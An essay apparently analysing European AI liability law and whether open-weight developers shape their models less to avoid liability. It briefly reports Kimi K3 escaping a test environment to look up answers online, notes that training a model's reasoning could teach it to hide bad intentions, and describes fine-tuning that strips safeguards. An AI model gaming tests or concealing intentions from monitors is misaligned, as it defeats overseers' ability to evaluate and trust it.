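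The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026, taking effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also added new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, and gave existing systems more time to label synthetic content (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The delay for high-risk systems doesn't suspend the duties of general-purpose model providers, which had already begun.

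### The one-third threshold

Companies often fine-tune models that somebody else made. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats the modifier as a new provider only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", in a passage that PYMNTS quotes. The guidelines suggest measuring this by computing power. Write *M* for the operations used in the modification and *T* for those used to train the original model. The modifier becomes a provider if:

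***M* / *T* > 1/3**

Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and another spends 10²² on making it safer. Then:

***M* / *T* = 10²² / (6 × 10²⁴) = 1/600, or about 0.17%**

The second company would need more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations to cross the threshold, which is 200 times what it used.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for modifiers who do not know how much computing power went into the original model. The substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. If the safety firm could not find out or estimate the original figure, and the model posed no systemic risk, its 10²² operations would be 30 percent of the threshold, still below it but by a much smaller margin.

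The computing power used in a modification is a poor measure of its effect. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the original training in the example. That may be enough to remove many of the model's refusals. The one-third criterion would exclude both a firm that removed refusals this way and a firm that added them, whereas under the Product Liability Directive it matters which firm increased the risk.

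The criterion is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that a modification using little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind the courts. As of early December 2026, neither the Omnibus nor any later guidance appears to have changed the threshold. A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as adding details of the new training to the existing documentation.

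### The open-source exemptions

Both laws make exceptions for free and open-source releases, but on different conditions.

| | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What qualifies** | Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity | A general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its architecture and use |
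| **What the developer avoids** | Liability under the Directive | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model |
| **What remains** | Claims under other national laws | The copyright policy and the summary of training content |
| **What ends the exemption** | Commercial supply | Charging for the model, or systemic risk |

Under the Directive, placing software in an open repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial, and recital 14 presumes that non-profit organisations usually act outside business. The supply becomes commercial if the developer charges for the software, or requires personal data in return and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

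A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify. The Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, which recital 26 says includes sponsoring campaigns. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, but is unsure. The company might also have trouble showing that its model is open-source software if it publishes the weights without the training code, or under a licence that forbids some uses.

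Even when an exemption applies, it doesn't protect companies further down the supply chain. If a charity publishes a free model and a business builds it into a commercial app, the business, not the charity, is liable for defects in the model.

Commercial companies can use the AI Act's exemption if they don't charge for the model itself or make money from it in some equivalent way. A model doesn't qualify if its licence permits only research or requires large companies to get separate permission. The exemption reduces paperwork more than responsibility for safety, because providers of models with systemic risk keep all their duties. The Act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited systems, or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

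### Release or shaping?

Neither exemption depends on the values a developer trains into its model. A charity that spends a year making its model safe is in the same position as one that publishes a raw base model. The main duties don't depend on those values either. The Directive's liability begins with commercial supply, and the AI Act's general-purpose duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which it can do by offering a download. A company may have to notify the Commission earlier, within two weeks of learning that its model will reach 10²⁵ operations.

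Suppose a company has trained a base model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and is deciding whether to shape its values before selling it in Europe. If the company doesn't, it is still a manufacturer and still the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risks. It also has a less safe product to defend in court and has done less to reduce the risks the Commission will ask about. It would have to keep the model off the European market to avoid these duties.

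A developer that shapes another company's model can take on legal responsibility, because a large enough change makes it a provider under the AI Act or a manufacturer under the Directive. Safety work would rarely use enough computing power to make the developer a provider. To become a manufacturer, it would usually have to make the model more dangerous or sell it under its own name. Post-training might also push a model past the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it was already close, since the Act counts fine-tuning that improves a model's capabilities. That gives a few developers a reason to limit total training, but it applies equally to pretraining.

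## Whose statement is a chatbot's answer in European courts?

European countries have no shared defamation law, so national courts decide whether a chatbot's false accusation counts as its developer's own statement. The clearest rulings so far come from Germany. There, someone whose reputation suffers from an unlawful statement can get a court order to stop it without proving fault, although damages do require fault. The claimant can seek the order against a direct interferer, whose own conduct caused the harm, or an indirect interferer, who contributed to someone else's conduct. German courts have usually treated search engines as indirect interferers. Under a 2018 Federal Court of Justice decision, a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation.

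### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its ordinary search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggests. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to companies that allegedly trap people in unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. The overview cited a law firm's warning that was about other companies and didn't mention the publisher.

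The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they used its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced much the same accusations. Google's overview later changed to include a warning against confusing the publisher with the dubious firm.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the two companies sought (LG München I, 2026). It held that Google was a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own content, with its own wording and structure and claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

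Google argued that readers could see from the links that the information came from other websites, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the overview was, in the broadcaster DW's translation, "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content". They compared it to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They also thought the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

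The judges also distinguished overviews from ordinary search results. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but Google could at least compare an overview with the pages behind it. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the other websites had never made these accusations. Eugene Volokh raised the same problem about American immunity for AI libel.

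Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Under that theory, careful safety work is no defence to an injunction, because a direct interferer is responsible regardless of fault. Google told DW that it invests heavily in the quality of its overviews. Evidence of that investment might help it defend against a claim for damages, but these publishers didn't bring one.

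The court granted this interim injunction without a full trial, based partly on a sworn statement. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. They also refused to ban two of the statements, one of which didn't appear in the overviews. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. As of early December 2026, no higher court appears to have ruled on the case.

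### Grok in Hamburg

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning group that says it receives no state money, directly or indirectly. In LG Hamburg (2025), an order of 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court banned xAI from repeating the claim.

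The court explained in two sentences that xAI was responsible for what Grok posted because it operated the account, and that it had in any case adopted the statements by presenting them there. Under German law, a company adopts someone else's content if a reasonable reader would think the company had accepted responsibility for it.

The court also observed that Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so readers will give them particular weight. A Georgia court took the opposite view of ChatGPT in Mark Walters's case, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Both courts were deciding whether readers would believe the statements, which is a different question from whose statements they were.

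The order carries limited weight as a precedent. The court ruled without a hearing, xAI offered nothing to show that the claim was true, and the published copy doesn't say whether the order became final. Campact also had an advantage that many victims lack. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that Campact found out about the claim because the exchange was public. Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, might never learn what a chatbot had told an employer in private.

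### Song lyrics and watermarks

In two rulings from November 2025, courts looked more closely at how companies train their models. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because they had written the prompts. On 11 November, another chamber of the Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument, reasoning that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and was responsible for its memorising the lyrics.

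Because the court emphasized that the prompts were simple, OpenAI could still argue that a user who works hard to extract a song is responsible for the copy. The court also rejected a claim that altered versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights, so the case doesn't establish liability for harm to reputation. The judgment was open to appeal.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the High Court of England and Wales considered images from Stability's model Stable Diffusion. Some carried distorted Getty watermarks because Stability had trained the model on watermarked photographs. Stability, too, blamed the user's prompt. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held Stability responsible because it controlled the training data.

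The judge found only limited trade mark infringement, involving early versions of the model. Getty's claim over the later versions failed because it had no evidence that anyone in Britain had used them to generate a watermark. Its main remaining copyright claim also failed, because she held that the model doesn't store copies of Getty's photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

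Getty originally claimed that some of the generated images copied its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those images. The block gave Getty what it had wanted from the court, and nobody treated this safeguard as a sign that the images were more clearly Stability's own.

### The hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which replaced a similar rule from 2000, a service that stores information for its users isn't liable for their illegal content if it doesn't know about the content, or if it promptly removes or blocks it once it does. This protection is weaker than Section 230's because a service can lose it by leaving up content it knows is illegal, and courts can still order the service to end an infringement.

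A host loses the exemption if it plays an active role, meaning one that gives it knowledge of or control over the content. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a dispute over sellers who infringed L'Oréal's trade marks, the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could store offers and charge for its service without playing an active role. Its role would be active if it promoted sellers' offers or helped sellers present them better.

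In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case about pirated uploads, the Court held that YouTube did not take an active role merely by indexing videos, recommending them to users, or using technology to detect infringing ones. A contrary ruling on detection would have given platforms the same reason to stop policing their content that American services had after *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. A separate EU rule now protects voluntary moderation.

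More recent judgments have narrowed the exemption. One concerned Coyote, a French driving app that passes on its users' reports. According to RPC's *The hosting defence*, the Court held that an operator exercises control if it uses an algorithm to decide, in its own interests, whether, how and in what order information appears. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* considers this compatible with the YouTube ruling, since basic recommendations can still be neutral. FitzGerald (2026), however, thinks in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the Coyote ruling guts Europe's equivalent of Section 230.

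In July 2026 the Court decided *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, a case about gambling advertisements on YouTube. It held that a platform can't claim to be neutral about a channel if it has reviewed the channel's main content before agreeing to share advertising revenue. According to the Court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), an operator that has used an algorithm to set the conditions for showing content can lose the exemption even if it never becomes aware of that content.

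Under that reasoning, shaping a model's values could matter when the model ranks other people's posts. Suppose a social network trains a language model to prefer certain opinions and lets it decide which posts users see. The network has chosen in advance, for its own reasons, what to promote, and might lose its exemption for those posts. Training the model only to find illegal posts should be much safer, because the Court accepted YouTube's detection technology.

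A chatbot's answer probably can't qualify for the exemption, however its developer trained it. Article 6 covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", and the shop owner who asked about Holt provided only a question. Recital 18 of the Act also excludes information that comes from the service itself, including material developed under its "editorial responsibility". The Munich court accordingly refused to apply the exemption to Google's overviews. A developer could still be a host for a false story that a user types in and saves. But for text the model writes, the developer has little protection to lose by shaping the model. The same is probably true in the United States.

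Holt would have another option that the Munich publishers lacked, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, but not companies, a right to have false information about them corrected. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) reports that the Court's December 2025 ruling in *Russmedia* stops a host from using the exemption to escape its GDPR duties. Those duties fall mainly on whoever decides why and how to process someone's data. A company that runs a base model makes that decision just as much as one that runs a heavily shaped assistant.

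### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a chatbot's answers. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, comes from Hungary. Like Company runs several news websites and says that Google's Gemini chatbot, which can retrieve current news from the web, reproduced its articles in 2023 and 2024. At the hearing in March 2026, according to a Courthouse News report by Hong, Google's lawyer said that the model "constructs text probabilistically". He accepted that there is still some chance that such a system will repeat existing text.

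Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November. In his view, as summarised in the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), publishers have no monopoly on the facts they report, but a chatbot's answer may infringe their rights if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. It may also matter whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall to reach the article.

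Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider hasn't taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively. The second ground resembles a test from *YouTube and Cyando*, under which a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows that users post pirated material and doesn't take appropriate measures against it.

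On the second ground, a developer that trains its model to paraphrase news articles, or filters out long passages of copied text, is less likely to be responsible than one that does neither. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that shaping a model increases responsibility. Such training or filtering would not necessarily protect a company whose product depends on copying, because the first ground would still apply.

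The judges don't have to follow Szpunar's advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as still under deliberation in late November. Szpunar (2026) cautions in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. A test for copied articles may not suit an invented accusation, since the accusation isn't copied from anyone.

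### Training in general and the shaping of values

Most of the courts' reasons for holding the company responsible would apply equally to a developer that had never shaped its model's values.

| Case | Main reason the company was responsible | Would it apply to a base model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews (Munich) | The system wrote new statements, and Google controlled it | Yes |
| Grok (Hamburg) | xAI ran the account and presented the posts there | Yes |
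| *GEMA* (Munich) | OpenAI chose the training data and designed the model | Yes |
| *Getty* (London) | Stability controlled the training data | Yes |
| *Like Company* (opinion only) | Copying is inherent in the business, or safeguards are inadequate | Yes, and more easily if it has no safeguards |

If three companies' chatbots falsely told a German employer that Holt had stolen money, the Munich reasoning would make each company responsible for its own chatbot's words. This would include the developer of the base model, because the model would have composed a new accusation and the developer would have chosen to offer the model to the public. The developer of the heavily shaped assistant could not escape an injunction by proving that it had trained the model to avoid such accusations, but that training would not put it in a worse position.

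None of these courts relied on a developer's choice of values to decide whose statement an output was. The Hamburg court came closest to considering how a model was trained to present itself when it mentioned Grok's claim to be factual. The court didn't say in its order whether xAI trained Grok to make that claim. If xAI did, the lesson is that developers should avoid training a model to sound more reliable than it is, and a model that admits uncertainty might be legally safer as well as more honest.

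Shaping a model's values might matter more to a company's defence based on freedom of expression. The Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the overview's opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. It treated the overview as Google's own statement for the purpose of liability, but not as an opinion Google held. A company that had deliberately trained its model to take a position could argue that the position was the company's own. That argument might help it defend a harsh opinion about a politician, but would do little to defend the accusation against Holt, because German law rarely protects false statements of fact.

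## Do open-weight releases show developers shaping models less to avoid liability?

Some companies have released open-weight models with little or no shaping, but there is no good public evidence that they did so for legal reasons. At least two developers did extra safety work because their weights would be open. Open-weight models are a good place to check whether developers act on the disincentive claim, which holds that liability rules reward them for shaping their models less. A company that gives its weights away can publish the base model and leave the shaping to whoever downloads it, while a company that sells a chatbot has to turn its base model into an assistant, because few customers would pay for a text predictor.

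### What the claim predicts

If developers shape open models less because they fear liability, four things should follow:

- More developers would release only a base model.
- A company's open models would have less safety training than the models it hosts itself.
- Licences and other documents would pass responsibility to users.
- Developers would cut back on shaping after lawsuits or rulings that made it look risky.

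If a company shaped its open models less than its hosted ones, that alone would be weak evidence that it was avoiding liability. The claim that liability discourages shaping applies to hosted models too, since a company is at least as exposed for a chatbot on its own website. The comparison is useful only if customers force the company to shape its hosted assistant, so that its legal preferences can affect only its open models.

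Releasing weights may also protect a developer by limiting what it knows about its model's outputs. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, that it doesn't receive the data they send to copies they run themselves. If such a copy accused Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, of theft, OpenAI would have no record of it. A company that wanted to avoid such knowledge could largely do so by releasing the weights, even if it had shaped the model heavily.

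Liability could also have the opposite effect. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that developers who may be liable for foreseeable harm have strong incentives to demonstrate due care by assessing risks, adding safeguards, avoiding high-risk activities and keeping the ability to limit harm after release. The last two precautions might lead a company not to release its weights at all. The companies most worried about liability may therefore be missing from any study of open models.

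### Eleven releases

The table covers eleven prominent releases, not a random sample. A "tuned" model has had some post-training, which may or may not include safety training.

| Release | Weights published | Documented shaping | Terms | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Base and tuned | Safety examples, human ratings, red-teaming | Meta's own licence and use policy | Openness benefits society |
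| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | Base and tuned | Example answers, but no moderation mechanism | Apache 2.0 | Openness fights censorship and bias |
| Grok-1 (March 2024) | Base only | None | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Tuned | A training stage for helpfulness and harmlessness | MIT | Supporting research |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Base and tuned | Filtered data, safety training | Google's own terms and use policy | Wider access to AI |
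| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Base and tuned | Safety training, with separate filter models | Meta's own licence and use policy | Openness drives innovation |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Both for most sizes | Some data filtering, training on ratings | Apache 2.0 | Reproducible research |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Tuned | Filtered data, training on the Model Spec, tampering tests | Apache 2.0 and a use policy | Wider access, customisation, research |
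| Apertus (September 2025) | Base and tuned | Training on a written charter of values | Apache 2.0 and a use policy | Transparency and legal compliance |
| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Base, tuned and intermediate versions | Safety examples | Apache 2.0 | Reproducible research |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Tuned | Extensive post-training, hacking material removed | Moonshot's own licence | Limiting misuse (for the removal) |

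Only Grok-1 was released as a base model alone. Seven of the releases included both a base model and a tuned one. Publishing both does little to distance a company from the tuned model, since anyone can download it, but it helps people who want to do their own tuning.

Other recent releases also involved a lot of post-training. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as its predecessor but spent far more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They also attribute the efficiency of Beam 1.0, from the American company Reflection, to well-developed post-training. But much of this work teaches skills such as coding, so it doesn't prove that developers are shaping their models' values more.

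In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed safety reporting by the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released language models in 2025, reading the documents for each one's most popular model. Six described choosing or filtering training data for safety, in accounts ranging from a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model, and none reported training a model to resist tampering.

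These gaps are weak evidence for the disincentive claim, because the study deliberately left out ordinary safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse, which isn't specific to open models. DeepSeek-R1 is marked "no mention" in every column of the study's results, although DeepSeek's own report describes a stage of training for harmlessness. Casper and colleagues also caution that a developer may have used a technique without reporting it.

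### Grok-1 and Mistral 7B

Grok-1 best fits the claim that liability discourages developers from shaping their models. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the weights as a "raw base model checkpoint" from pretraining that ended in October 2023. Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* notes that the model should not be expected to perform well as a chatbot without further training. xAI was selling access to a tuned Grok chatbot on X at the time, so the model it gave away was less shaped than the one it hosted.

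xAI gave no reason in its announcement, and there are other plausible ones. The tuned chatbot was its product, and giving away a five-month-old base model cost it less than giving away the finished version. The timing also suggests publicity. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, promised the release less than two weeks after suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its commitment to openness. When xAI next released weights, for Grok 2 in August 2025, it published a post-trained model. By then an American judge had let product claims against Character.AI go ahead, so a company that was avoiding shaping for legal reasons had more cause to worry than in 2024.

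Mistral, a French company, released a tuned version of its first model with very few safeguards. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that the safety researcher Paul Röttger asked the model 178 questions and found that it would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and explain how to kill one's wife. It did refuse some requests. When asked how to beat a wife, for example, it declined and suggested a therapist.

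Röttger complained that Mistral hadn't mentioned safety at all. After he published his results, Mistral added a notice that the tuned model was a "quick demonstration" without "any moderation mechanism", and said it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. A company that had left out safeguards because its lawyers advised it to would probably have included that notice from the start. The notice may help Mistral against a claim that it failed to warn users, but it also confirms that the model lacked a safeguard that competitors had.

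Mistral later said it had left some of its early models untuned for safety so that users could test and refine moderation for their own purposes. It has since released moderation tools. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* offers an optional system prompt with which, according to the company, its models declined every harmful request in a test set. They could still explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. In *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company announced a separate classifier that sorts text into nine categories and that customers can adapt to their own standards. It called system-level safeguards "critical". Customers of its hosted service can now also set guardrails that block a request.

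Leaving these choices to customers might shift some responsibility to them, so Mistral could have a legal motive for its approach. But Mistral also built, tested and advertised safety tools, which would give a claimant plenty of evidence that it knew what its models could do without them.

### Extra work because the weights are open

OpenAI released only tuned versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that it aimed to align them with its Model Spec, using a process similar to the one for its hosted model o4-mini. It filtered some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers out of the pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. The models did about as well as its leading hosted models on its internal safety tests.

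OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, which it had not done for its hosted models. It used specialised biology and cybersecurity data and produced versions that didn't refuse. Even these versions fell short of the capability level that OpenAI classes as high risk. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI published the results. A company trying to avoid evidence that it knew about risks would be unlikely to run this experiment, because it shows that OpenAI foresaw how people might misuse the model.

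OpenAI's hosted models still have more protection than gpt-oss, but it comes mainly from filters and monitoring on OpenAI's servers, not from the models' training. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some businesses using gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to match that protection.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a safety policy. Companies have very different requirements for what their applications may do, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*, so each writes its own policy. The model applies the policy and explains its reasoning, according to TechInformed. If the filter lets through a false accusation because of a gap in the policy, the business that wrote the policy may share responsibility. But OpenAI released the tool as an addition to gpt-oss, which it had already trained to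 refuse some requests.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports a more unusual change by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, which removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version still did much better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

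Removing material about hacking mainly limits what a model can do, and is less clearly a choice about its values. Still, Moonshot did this safety work deliberately because the release was open, whereas if the disincentive claim were right, companies would do less in that situation. Moonshot also shaped the rest of the model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company published the weights in early November.

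Moonshot may have had reputational and political reasons for caution. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to find the answers online, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

### Licences and use policies

Nearly all open-weight developers disclaim responsibility in some way. Under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, users accept a model "as is", with no warranty, and the developer disclaims liability for damage. Meta and Google include similar terms in their own licences. But the MIT licence dates from the 1980s and Apache 2.0 from 2004, so their disclaimers can't be a response to lawsuits about chatbots.

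The Apache 2.0 licence also gives a developer the same disclaimer however much it shapes its model. Renard Lavaud, Lachaux and colleagues released both the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B under this licence, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, which is much more heavily shaped.

These disclaimers offer limited protection. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that many jurisdictions restrict them, and that in Quebec nobody can waive liability for bodily harm. The disclaimers also do not bind someone like Maria Holt, who never accepted the licence.

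Use policies, which list forbidden uses, are closer to a deliberate attempt to pass on responsibility. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. They found the following:

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
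|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Developers who mainly wanted to protect themselves from lawsuits would probably take more care over their terms. Seventy-five of the models had no explicit licence, and so perhaps no disclaimer. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models but didn't refer to it in the model cards or licences. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is binding, since American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user may never have seen. They also argue that the broad rights granted by Apache 2.0 are incompatible with restrictions on use, which makes OpenAI's combination of that licence with a use policy legally awkward.

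They also counted safety-related keywords in the cards and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The developer's identity was a much better predictor, with Meta and Google using more of these words than Alibaba. A popular model exposes its developer to more claims, so if liability strongly influenced what developers write, the cards for popular models should differ from the rest. But a developer usually writes the card before it knows how popular a model will be, and keywords are a poor measure of how it trained the model.

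The Swiss institutions behind Apertus tried harder than most to protect themselves. Their use policy requires users to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims. It also says the developers will supply a filter for personal data that people have asked them to delete, which users are advised to download every six months. The filter might help Maria Holt, whose name could be added to it. These developers were evidently thinking about legal risk, yet they trained the tuned model on a charter of values and offered the filter as an additional safeguard.

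Brand and Lambert think licences are becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary", so they find DeepSeek's continued use of the MIT licence for V4.1 Flash notable. Moonshot AI lists a model-specific licence for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. But a company may write its own licence for commercial reasons, such as stopping large competitors from selling access to its model. Only a term about responsibility for outputs would be relevant to the disincentive claim.

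### Has any developer given liability as its reason?

Mistral, OpenAI and Moonshot gave reasons for their choices when they announced these releases, and none of them said it had shaped its model less to avoid liability. No well-known study measures whether liability has this effect. To explain why developers report so few safeguards against tampering, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use them, may not document them, or may lack effective methods. They don't suggest that developers are avoiding legal responsibility.

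Developers have sometimes explained why they chose to shape a model less. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta said it had not filtered toxic material more aggressively from the pretraining data because doing so would make the model less useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech. It also thought the less filtered model would need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. Meta warned that people should deploy the models only after significant safety tuning. This gives users responsibility, but Meta had done that tuning itself for the chat version.

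OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acceptable. That reasoning may therefore contain harmful language, and OpenAI tells developers not to show it directly to users. OpenAI held back this training as a safety measure, explaining that training a model to keep its reasoning clean could teach it to hide bad intentions, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect. It has followed the same principle for its hosted reasoning models.

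A company may also train its model to refuse less, which is different from shaping it less. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and presented this as a way to reduce political bias. Meta had still changed the model's values, and a lawyer could attribute the result to the company just as easily as before.

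These explanations can't rule out a legal motive. A company that had cut its safety work on legal advice would probably not say so in a model card, where a claimant could quote it. Such an admission is more likely to appear in securities filings, comments to regulators, interviews or documents disclosed in lawsuits.

Legal risk influences some release decisions. In 2024 Meta withheld the rights to its new image-reading Llama models from people and companies based in the European Union, citing unpredictable European regulation, and it kept the restriction for Llama 4. Meta limited who could use the models but continued to train and release tuned versions elsewhere. It was responding mainly to regulation, though, not to a claim for compensation.

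### Other reasons to shape an open model less

Customisation may be the most important rival explanation. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) describes how businesses download an open model and fine-tune it for their own work. The Chinese screen manufacturer BOE added its own industrial knowledge to an open model to help run its factories, and a developer in Singapore used Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages. Companies like these may prefer a base model, or one with few fixed habits, because they would otherwise have to train some habits away.

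Shaping also costs money. Mistral was a small company in 2023, and its tuned model was only a demonstration. Computing power isn't always the main expense. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 method that filtered dangerous material out of training data using less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Writing good examples, hiring raters and testing in many languages may cost more. A small developer could decide against such work even if no court could hold it liable.

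Less shaped models are especially valuable for research because scientists studying what safety training does need the model from both before and after the training. This explains why the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind OLMo, publishes versions from several stages. If it wanted to avoid association with a shaped model, it had no reason to publish the tuned versions.

Competition explains why companies release their weights better than it explains how much they shape their models. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. According to People's Daily, developers can still earn money from open models by hosting them, fine-tuning them and building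 agents. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise suggests that strategy may matter alongside ideals such as open science. Companies that compete for users have good reason to publish a polished assistant, but a company that sells fine-tuning can leave some of the polishing for paying customers.

Chinese developers also have to follow their government's content rules. Measures that took effect in 2023 make a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public responsible as the producer of the content, which must reflect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The measures cover only models that a company offers to the public in China, so they may not apply to releasing weights for download. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all run public chatbots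 there, and some of the required shaping ends up in the weights. Testers found that DeepSeek-R1 avoided certain political subjects even without the company's filters.

These rules make Chinese models a poor test of the disincentive claim, because their developers would have to shape them even if American courts penalised it. If a Chinese company does less of some other kind of safety training, that may be because its regulators don't require it.

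A developer may put less effort into refusals because other people can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that even ordinary customisation can weaken them. These altered models are not evidence of the original developer's motives, because other people made them.

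Users can weaken the safeguards of hosted models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted but let customers fine-tune. But OpenAI could inspect its customers' training data or close their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

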